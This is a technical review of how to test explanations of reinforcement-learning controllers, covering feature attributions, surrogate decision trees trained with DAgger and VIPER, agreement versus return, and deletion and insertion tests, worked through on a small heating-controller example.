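# Measuring the faithfulness, stability and counterfactual validity of explanations for reinforcement-learning controllers

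## Controllers, their explanations and the three questions to ask of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Engineers use the method for video games, robots and industrial plants. A trained agent that runs a machine is called a controller, and it acts as a rule that decides what the machine does at each step. The rule is usually stored in a neural network that people can't read, so many researchers now work on explaining what such networks do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers. Checking whether the explanations are correct is a separate and harder problem.

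The state $s$ is the list of features that the agent receives, such as temperatures or pixel values. The policy $\pi$ is the learned rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy returns one action for each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action and then draws one. Actions can be discrete (heating on or off) or continuous (a valve open by 37%). When testing a discrete action, it is enough to check whether it changed, but for a continuous action the tester has to decide how large a change counts.

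The agent's aim is the return, the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

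Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$. Heating a house now gives a reward of −1 and keeps it comfortable for the next two hours, so the return is −1. Leaving the heating off gives a reward of 0 now and −1 for discomfort in each of those two hours, so the return is −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value turns the heating on, so the value of the state is −1, the advantage of heating is 0 and the advantage of leaving it off is −0.71. In a draughty house, both Q-values might be 5 points lower with the advantages unchanged, because a Q-value depends on how bad the situation is as well as how bad the action is, and the advantage keeps only the part about the action.

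### A heating controller small enough to check by hand

Real policies are too large to verify an explanation by arithmetic, so it helps to have one that isn't. Take a controller that receives three numbers: $e$, how many degrees the room is below its target; $d$, the forecast fall in outdoor temperature; and $p$, how far the electricity price is above average. It can heat or stay off. Its action margin, the score of heating minus the score of staying off, is

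$$m = 2\max(e, 2d) - p$$

and it heats when $m$ is positive. At $e = 1$, $d = 0.5$, $p = 1$ the margin is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, so it heats. At this state $e$ and $2d$ are equal. The cold room and the cold forecast are each enough to turn the heating on without the other, and that small awkwardness is enough to make explanation methods disagree.

### How the explanations are produced

An attribution gives each input feature a score. The oldest kind uses the gradient, the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ of some output $f$ with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. For images, the scores form a saliency map. Gradients take little compute and are well defined in most places, but they can miss a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1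 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

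In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For functions that are smooth enough, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Plain gradients are still used, often averaged to reduce noise. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages them over 20 noisy copies of each input, and takes the derivative of an internal layer rather than of the action's score. The resulting map shows which parts of the input affect that layer, and these may differ from the parts that affect the decision.

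Perturbation methods skip the calculus. They alter part of the input, run the policy again and record the change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small round patch of the game screen and score the patch by

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the raw action scores before the network converts them to probabilities, $I$ is the original screen and $I'$ the blurred one. They chose a blur over a grey square because a grey square adds edges and colour of its own.

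This score counts changes to every action, not only the one being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with a bishop move. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the estimated value of every move, so the older methods mark it as salient. The paper's method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values to relative preferences $P$ and takes the drop for the chosen action, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$. It then computes $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$, where $D_{KL}$ measures how much the perturbation changes the relative preferences among the other actions. The saliency is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$, which is low if either is low.

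The simplest perturbation test for the heating controller is to set one input to zero and subtract the new margin from the old one. Setting $e$ to zero leaves the margin at 1 because of the forecast, so $e$ scores 0. Setting $d$ to zero also leaves it at 1, because the room is cold, so $d$ scores 0 too. Setting $p$ to zero raises the margin to 2, so $p$ scores −1. A naive reading of these scores is that the temperature inputs contributed nothing to the decision to heat.

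LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, alters many features at once. It draws random variants of the input, queries the model on each, weights each variant by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear with few terms, to the answers. Formally it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error, $\pi_x$ the closeness weight (not a policy, despite the letter) and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. The slopes of $g$ are the feature scores. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is very non-linear even near the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist, though the size of the error at least gives some warning.

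Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Features take the part of the players, and an output of the model is the payoff. With $N$ the set of $n$ features and $v(C)$ the output when only the features in $C$ are known, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

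The formula defines a feature's attribution as the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier attribution methods under this formula and named the result SHAP.

The formula doesn't specify how to represent an "unknown" feature, but a network needs a number for every input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several incompatible answers, which they think take away the significance of the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values. The simplest version, Baseline Shapley, replaces each unknown feature with a fixed value. Zero is a common choice but often an arbitrary one, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. For the heating controller,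 zero happens to be meaningful because it represents a room at its target, no forecast fall and an average price.

With all three replacement values at zero, the controller's margin is 0 when no feature is known. There are six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | $e$ adds | $d$ adds | $p$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, d, p | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| e, p, d | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| d, e, p | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| d, p, e | 0 | 2 | −1 |
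| p, e, d | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| p, d, e | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The Shapley values are therefore 1 for $e$, 1 for $d$ and −1 for $p$, which add up to the margin of 1. Whichever of $e$ and $d$ is added first contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 1. The one-at-a-time scores were 0, 0 and −1. Both calculations are correct for the same decision, but the one-at-a-time scores measure the effect of removing a feature while the others stay, whereas Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added.

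A LIME-style linear fit to the eight on-off combinations, with equal weights, gives slopes of 1, 1 and −1, the same as the Shapley values. But its constant is 0.5, and it predicts a margin of 1.5 where the true margin is 1. The fit is off by 0.5 at all eight points, which the slopes alone don't show.

Explanations also differ in which output they explain. *ReShap* (2026) defines the Shapley game separately for deterministic policies, which output actions, and stochastic ones, which output probabilities. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate an agent's behaviour from its outcomes (the return it actually collects) and from predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a car turns right because a road sign points right, although the left-hand route is just as long. The sign's direction explains the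 turn but doesn't affect the distance driven. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that Shapley values of a value function explain only its predictions, not how the agent behaves or how well it does.

A surrogate is a readable model that replaces the policy. Saulières counts 34 works that train one, and 17 of them use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train their tree with the DAgger algorithm, which fits a tree to the policy's recorded choices, collects more states by running both the tree and the policy, labels those states with the policy's actions, and fits again on the enlarged set. The tree therefore also learns from states that its own mistakes lead to.

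Other explanation methods can contain surrogates that are easy to miss. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of trees to imitate a policy, then computes Shapley values for the trees. These values are exact for the trees, but they describe the policy only to the extent that the trees imitate it accurately.

Counterfactual states answer "what would have changed it?" Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual recipe from supervised learning: write a loss that rewards a different output and penalises distance from the original input, then search for the input with the lowest loss. In its barest form, for a policy,

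$$s^* = \arg\min_{s'} \; \mathrm{dist}(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

where $a'$ is the other action. For the heating controller, "had the price been 2.5, it would have stayed off" describes such a state, though not the nearest one: the margin there is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

The newest form of explanation is text. Zhang and colleagues turn the tests on a state's path through their decision tree into sentences, and put these into a language model's prompt with a description of the environment, worked examples and the action to explain. The model then writes the explanation. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write explanations of agents' decisions.

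### Three questions

The most basic question is whether an explanation agrees with what the policy computes. This agreement is called faithfulness or, in many papers, fidelity. An attribution is faithful if the features it ranks highly are the ones that change the output, and a surrogate is faithful if it picks the same actions as the policy. There are many measures of faithfulness, and they conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each measure into three choices: which comparisons to draw, how to assess each comparison, and how to aggregate the results. Changing any of these can change the ranking of explanations, so a claim that a method is faithful means little unless it specifies the test.

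Stability is about how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly. If the room temperature shifts by a hundredth of a degree and the controller still heats for the same reasons, the explanation should hardly change. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because one that attributed every action to the price, whatever the state, would be perfectly stable and mostly wrong.

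The third question is whether the policy chooses the other action when queried in a proposed counterfactual state. The method's validity is the share of proposed states in which it does. This is the easiest of the three questions to answer because it takes only one query per state. However, a method can pass by proposing a state so far from the original that almost any policy would act differently.

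### Why a convincing explanation can still be wrong

"The heating is on because the room is a degree too cold" is a misleading account of what the decision depends on, though most people in the house would accept it. If $e$ is set to zero, the margin is still 1 and the heating stays on, so anyone who warmed the room and waited for the radiator to switch off would be puzzled. The explanation isn't exactly false, since the cold room would have been enough to turn the heating on without the forecast.

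Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation's ability to convince people "plausibility" and insist on distinguishing it from faithfulness. They argue against asking people to judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would do better at their task, although the highlighted text would have nothing to do with its predictions.

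The chess study by Puri and colleagues shows how easily the two are confused. Forty players worked on fifteen puzzles. They solved 56.67% with no saliency map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps, and 40.84% and 24.60% with maps from two earlier methods. This is good evidence that SARFA's maps help people solve the puzzles, but much weaker evidence that the maps match the engine's computation, because a chess teacher who had never seen the engine could help just as much by marking the key pieces. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raise this objection to another test in Puri and colleagues' paper, which compared the maps with pieces that human experts had marked.

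Researchers have also relied on untested explanations. In 2019, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Fluent text probably makes the problem worse, since Zhang and colleagues saw in their user studies that laypeople tend to struggle to spot facts that a language model has made up.

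### What makes a policy harder to test than a classifier

A classifier only labels its input, but a policy may choose an action for the sake of a reward that arrives much later. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a grid-world agent that goes right because it picked up a blue key earlier and the blue lock is in that direction. They conclude that scores for the current features cannot be the whole explanation. This is true if the explanation is meant to show why the behaviour makes sense. If it is meant to show what the policy computes, the answer depends on whether the policy has memory. A policy without memory can use only its current input, so scores for that input can in principle cover everything it uses. The Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied carry memory from frame to frame, so a saliency map of the latest frame omits what they retain from earlier frames.

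A controller's actions also change its later inputs. A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a copy of the heating controller that skips an hour of heating starts the next hour in a colder room, and may then reach a state that the original controller never visits. So agreement on recorded states can overstate how closely the copy would match the original in use. Reinforcement learning also has no standard test set of states. Huber and colleagues had to take theirs from the agents' own play, 1,000 states per game, and when they needed a subset of 10 for tuning, some ways of choosing it did worse than picking at random.

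The scale of a controller's outputs can also distort a test. A value-based agent returns Q-values, and in one of the games Huber and colleagues used, these were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. A test that averages raw changes in Q-value would mostly measure the states with high values. Huber and colleagues therefore scored the maps twice, once against a rescaled Q-value and once against the advantage.

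Finally, nobody has a list of the true reasons for a controller's actions. Classifiers have the same problem, but their testers can at least use human labels, for instance by checking whether a saliency map highlights the bird in an image. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust even this check, because the leaf under a butterfly may be real evidence for the label "butterfly". They also report that they could think of no experiment that would distinguish between a bad explanation, a badly behaved model and a side effect of feeding the model unnatural inputs. Policies usually lack even human labels, because several actions may be equally good and the best one may be unknown. Zhang and colleagues found no existing set of high-quality explanations for agents' behaviour, so they wrote the agents' policies by hand in order to know the reasons in advance. The agents in those tests had therefore not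 learned their behaviour.

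## How well a simplified copy agrees with the policy

A surrogate can explain a policy only if the two choose the same actions. The usual test gives both of them the same states and counts the matches. If $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate and $S$ is a set of $n$ test states, the action agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a stochastic policy, the comparison can use its most probable action.

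Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so testers measure the size of the error instead. The mean squared error (MSE) averages $(\pi(s) - \hat\pi(s))^2$ over the test states, and $R^2$ compares it with how much the policy's own actions vary:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance of } \pi(s)}$$

Suppose a copy sets a heating valve 2 percentage points too high or too low every time, so its MSE is 4. If the policy's settings have a standard deviation of 20 points, $R^2$ is 0.99. On a calm night, when the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the same errors give an $R^2$ of 0.36.

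Neither number reflects the order of the actions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a small decision tree to copy a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree's forces tracked the network's closely on recorded states, and it kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching the network's return. But when the tree ran the cart itself, it switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, while the network pushed smoothly. This difference would affect a real motor, although it doesn't affect the reward.

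### Whose states, and how many

The agreement figure also depends on which controller was running when the states were recorded. Suppose a copy of the heating controller ignores the forecast and heats when $2e - p$ is positive. For four hours, the price stays at $p = 1$ and the forecast fall stays at $d = 0.5$. The room warms by 0.4 degrees in an hour with heating and cools by 0.4 in an hour without it, and $e$ starts at 0.2.

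The policy heats in all four hours, because the forecast alone gives it a margin of 1, and it passes through $e$ = 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1. The copy would stay off in all four states, so agreement is 0%. If the copy runs the house, it stays off at $e = 0.2$, the room cools to $e = 0.6$, the copy heats it back to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. The policy would heat in both states, so agreement is 50%. Agreement is more often higher on the policy's states, because the copy was usually trained on them, but the bias can go either way.

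Disturbances can also lower agreement. *xSRL* (2024) builds a graph that predicts an agent's actions, and its predictions matched 63.4% of them in normal running but only 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, collected only stressed states, in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit. This is sensible for studying emergencies, but agreement on these states is little evidence of how the copy behaves when the grid is not stressed.

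There is also the problem that successive states resemble each other. If a copy misreads the screen in one frame of a video game, it will probably misread the next frame as well, so 1,000 consecutive frames are not 1,000 independent samples. A standard approximation is that if agreement at one step has correlation $\rho$ with agreement at the next, and the correlation fades geometrically, then $n$ steps carry about as much information as

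$$n\,\frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, 1,000 frames are worth about 53. For a measured agreement of 90%, the 95% margin of error is then about 8 points either way, where a naive calculation gives 2.

This makes the size of a dataset a poor guide to the precision of the agreement estimate. The Pong set in the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues has 4,000 frames, which may come from only a handful of games. It is safer to calculate agreement for each episode and treat the episodes as the samples. Each episode should also go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because a random split of frames puts near-duplicates in both. Dmitruka and Freivalds stored each state three times, with a newly sampled action each time, so a split of their data has to keep the copies of each state together. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control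 through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) splits its data by time, with trees that were trained on two months of heating data and tested on 14 other days.

### Rare actions and long episodes

A copy can be useless even when its agreement with the policy is high and precisely measured. In the game Flappy Bird, the player keeps a bird in the air by flapping at the right moments. If the policy chooses "do nothing" ten times as often as "flap", a copy that never flaps agrees with it in 10 states out of 11, or 91%, but lets the bird fall to the ground. Reporting agreement separately for each action reveals the problem, since the copy scores 100% on "do nothing" and 0% on "flap".

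Real policies can be more lopsided than that. *ReShap* tested one training algorithm on Ms. Pac-Man that produced a policy that always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it trivially. In the power-grid study, one leaf of the tree covered 89.6% of the samples and always gave the same one of 219 actions. The tree agreed with the policy's most probable action in 78.3% of test states. The baseline for comparison is the agreement of a copy that always gives that leaf's action. The tree's action was among the policy's three most probable in 99.9% of states, but this is probably an easy test when two actions dominate.

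A high agreement rate per step can also be misleading when episodes are long. If a copy agrees with the policy on 98% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of a 200-step episode with no disagreement is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%. On average, the copy will disagree with the policy about four times per episode.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the copy were wrong at every step of one episode in fifty and right everywhere else, agreement would still be 98%, and 98% of episodes would have no disagreements. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), decision trees copied the policies of a team of simulated drones with 97.9% agreement, in episodes of up to 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound on how far the drones' probability of an accident can exceed the trees'.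 The bound is the number of steps times the disagreement rate, or 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The location of the disagreements between the trees and the networks mattered much more than their number. Of these disagreements, 68% were in crowded states, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% were in states close to a collision. The safety figures for the trees and the networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the chance of capturing all the targets differed by 4.4 points.

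### DAgger: training the copy on its own mistakes

A copy has no training for the states that only its own errors lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the resulting extra cost over an episode of $T$ steps in which each step costs at most 1. If the copy errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on the policy's states, the extra cost can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$, because the copy can make its first error at any of the $T$ steps and may then keep erring until the end. If $\varepsilon$ is instead the error rate on the states the copy visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the policy takes over immediately afterwards. With $T = 200$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the first bound is 40 and the second is 1.

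Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used for their tree. The first copy learns from recordings of the policy. Each round then runs the latest copy, labels the states it reaches with the policy's actions instead of the copy's own, and fits a new copy to all the data so far. The algorithm returns the copy that does best in validation. In the early rounds, the policy can choose some of the actions, because a bad first copy may spend time in states that later copies never reach.

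The original DAgger experiments show why more recordings of the policy don't solve the problem. In a kart-racing game, a simple controller that learned only from a human's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. When trained with DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a copy that ended up right against one had no example to follow and stayed stuck. DAgger's later rounds added those states to the training data, along with the actions the expert would take to get past the obstacle.

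A much larger comparison by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), has since supported this. They fitted about 40,000 linear rules, trees and small networks to existing policies. On both classic control problems and simulated robots, copies trained with DAgger received more reward than copies trained only on states the original policy visited.

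### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of an error

DAgger treats all wrong actions alike, although some hardly matter and others end the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, keep DAgger's loop but, before fitting each tree, redraw the training states with probability proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the cost of the worst action in that state. They call the method VIPER. In the house from the previous section, staying off had an advantage of −0.71, so the weight is 0.71. A state where the two actions are worth −1 and −1.05 gets a weight of 0.05, so VIPER draws it about a fourteenth as often.

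The idea rests on an exact result. With no discounting, the return that a copy loses compared with the policy is

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\bigr]$$

where $V$ and $Q$ belong to the policy and the average runs over the states that the copy visits. Each term is the advantage of the copy's action with its sign reversed. Agreement replaces each term with 0 or 1, and so loses the information about cost.

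Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the copy that agrees with the policy more often earns less reward. A corridor has a large prize just off its left-hand side and a very slightly smaller one at its right-hand end. The best policy walks left and turns off to reach the large prize. A copy that always goes left misses only the turn but gets nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees with the policy almost everywhere and collects nearly the full reward.

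The VIPER experiments used problems that are small by today's standards, but the reductions in tree size were large. On a version of Atari Pong with seven numbers as input, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For balancing a pole on a cart, 3 nodes were enough. The policy for the half-cheetah, a running robot, was harder to compress. A tree of 9,757 nodes got a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that the trade-off between size and performance in VIPER's trees could still be improved.

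VIPER needs Q-values and a policy that it can query at any time. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, removed the second requirement by training a linear copy on a fixed set of recordings, with one term that rewards imitation and another that rewards actions with a high advantage. They tested it on a pole-balancing task with 100 numbered actions, many of which apply the same force. A copy that picks a different number from the policy therefore counts as disagreeing even when the force is the same. Adding the advantage term gave a higher and steadier return on this task. In a second task, where small errors did little harm, plain imitation was good enough.

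### Agreement beside return

Two evaluations from 2026 report both measures for the same copies. The *ReShap* results come from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with a policy trained using DQN, a Q-learning algorithm. The logistic regression in the table computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

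| Study and task | Copy | Agreement | Return, as % of the policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReShap*, LunarLander | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| *ReShap*, LunarLander | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds, power grid | Decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds, power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 123.2% |

In LunarLander, the copy with lower agreement earned over four times as much return, and on the power grid, a 15-point gap in agreement made no difference to return. Expressing return as a percentage of the original policy's return exaggerates such differences when the original policy is weak, as this DQN policy was, so 198.4% is less impressive than it sounds. Even so, agreement did not predict return in these results.

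Most other recent studies report return first. In the comparison by Kohler and colleagues, copies almost always matched the original's return on classic control problems, but on average earned less on simulated robots and Atari games. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed its trees up to 1,024 leaves and found a similar pattern. Returns were close to the original's in most tasks but much lower for two simulated robots. In LunarLander, its tree, too, earned a higher return than the network it had copied.

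A copy that earns more than the original policy is a better controller, but its higher reward is a problem if the copy is meant to explain the original. By the sum above, a copy can earn more than a deterministic policy only by choosing different actions in some states where the choice affects the reward. With a stochastic policy, the higher reward may be less of a concern. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the copies in their power grid earn more because the original draws its actions at random and sometimes draws a bad one, while the copies always take the same action in a given state.

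*ReShap* uses return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That order is right for a copy that will replace the policy, but agreement should be the main measure when the copy is meant to explain the policy.

### The same actions for different reasons

Even perfect agreement and equal return don't show that a copy works the way the policy does. Suppose that $e$ equals $2d$ in every state the house meets, so the room is cold exactly when the forecast is. One copy ignores the forecast and heats when $2e - p$ is positive. Another ignores the room and heats when $4d - p$ is positive. The policy uses both the room and the forecast, yet both copies agree with it in 100% of these states and earn the same return. No test on these states could distinguish the copies, but on a cold day with a mild forecast the second would leave the heating off.

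Simplified copies of a power-grid policy seem to have relied on different features from the policy itself. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values between states and recording the effect. The original policy depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while both copies depended mostly on which elements were connected to which busbar (a shared connection point in a substation). An engineer who read the tree copy to learn which features the policy depends on would get the wrong answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because shuffling gives unreliable results when features are correlated, as the paper warns, and the copies' agreement with the policy was far from perfect anyway.

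Attributions computed on a surrogate have the same weakness. In TabularSHAP, for example, Xiong and colleagues imitate the policy with an ensemble of trees, then use TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, to compute Shapley values for the ensemble. They argue that tree ensembles often imitate policies well when the inputs are a table of meaningful features.

At the state $e = 1$, $d = 0.5$, $p = 1$, with zeros as replacement values, the heating policy's Shapley values were 1 for the room, 1 for the forecast and −1 for the price. The copy that ignores the forecast gives 2, 0 and −1, and the copy that ignores the room gives 0, 2 and −1. All three sets add up to the correct margin of 1, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the copies' errors. In the example code that Xiong and colleagues provide, TabularSHAP receives only the recorded states and actions, so it can't distinguish two policies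 that acted alike in those states but would act differently elsewhere. The next section covers how its scores perform when testers alter the features and query a model again.

A high agreement figure makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Shapley values rely on altered inputs that can lie far from the states where agreement was measured.

### What a copy is good for

One response is to do without surrogates, and *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this by searching the policy's own outputs directly. But people can read a small surrogate tree from top to bottom and dispute its rules, which they can't do with a set of feature scores. The power-grid tree has 100 leaves, and its first test checks which busbar one particular element is on. Larger surrogates are harder to read. The forest in the same study has 190,628 nodes, and the drone trees have about 1,800 branching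 points each, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions.

Software can also check a tree's behaviour in every state, whereas testing covers only some. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, which scored perfectly over 50 games. A theorem prover then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle may oscillate and miss it. They fixed this by adding one node to the top of the tree, then reran the check and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The whole check took under five seconds.

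The original network didn't lose in that case, so the flaw was in the copy alone. This mismatch is a problem if the tree is supposed to explain the network, but not if the tree replaces it, because the tree's rules are then the real reasons for the actions. The trees in the heat-pump study are meant for this second use and have only 3 to 31 decision nodes. Given enough nodes, the best trees earned close to the original controller's reward.

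If the network is still used as the controller, a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the controller. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for their trees, using a model of the neighbouring drones estimated from simulations. To find out whether the networks were equally safe, they had to run the networks for 10,000 episodes, and measured 0.2%.

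## Testing feature scores by removing and restoring inputs

Testers check feature scores by altering the controller's inputs. They can't count matching actions, as they do for a surrogate, because feature scores don't choose actions. If the scores are right, removing the highest-ranked features should change the decision, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should hardly affect it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the common way to check fidelity in the field, with the agent's loss of performance as the measure.

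### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test starts by ranking the features from the highest score to the lowest. The tester replaces the top feature with a neutral value, such as zero or grey, and records the model's output for the original decision. The tester then replaces the second feature as well, and carries on until nothing of the original state is left. Insertion runs the other way, from a fully neutral state, and restores the features in order of rank. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed both tests for image classifiers and summarised each by the area under its curve. If $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ of $n$ steps and $f$ is the output, the area is

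$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(s^{(k-1)}) + f(s^{(k)})}{2}$$

A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve, because the output drops early, and a large area under the insertion curve. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't rely on people marking the right object in the picture, since a network may also use the background.

For the heating controller, the output is the margin and the replacement value is zero. The Shapley values were 1 for the room, 1 for the forecast and −1 for the price, so the ranking is $e$, $d$, $p$, with the tie between $e$ and $d$ broken arbitrarily.

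| Step | Margin in deletion | Margin in insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| After $e$ | 1 | 2 |
| After $d$ | −1 | 2 |
| After $p$ | 0 | 1 |

The deletion area is (1 + 0 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.17, and the insertion area is (1 + 2 + 1.5)/3 = 1.5. A ranking that puts the price first gets 1.5 for deletion and about 0.17 for insertion. The random control, the average over all six possible rankings, is 0.94 on both tests.

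*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. Here that gives 1.33 for the Shapley ranking and −1.33 for the ranking with the price first. The average over all rankings is 0, because removing features in one order passes through the same states as restoring them in the reverse order. The zero average is guaranteed only when both tests use the same replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones, a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

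Both tests use only the order of the features, not the size of their scores. The one-at-a-time scores of 0, 0 and −1 rank the heating controller's inputs in the same order as the Shapley values, so both sets of scores get the same areas, even though the zeros make it seem that the temperature inputs contributed nothing.

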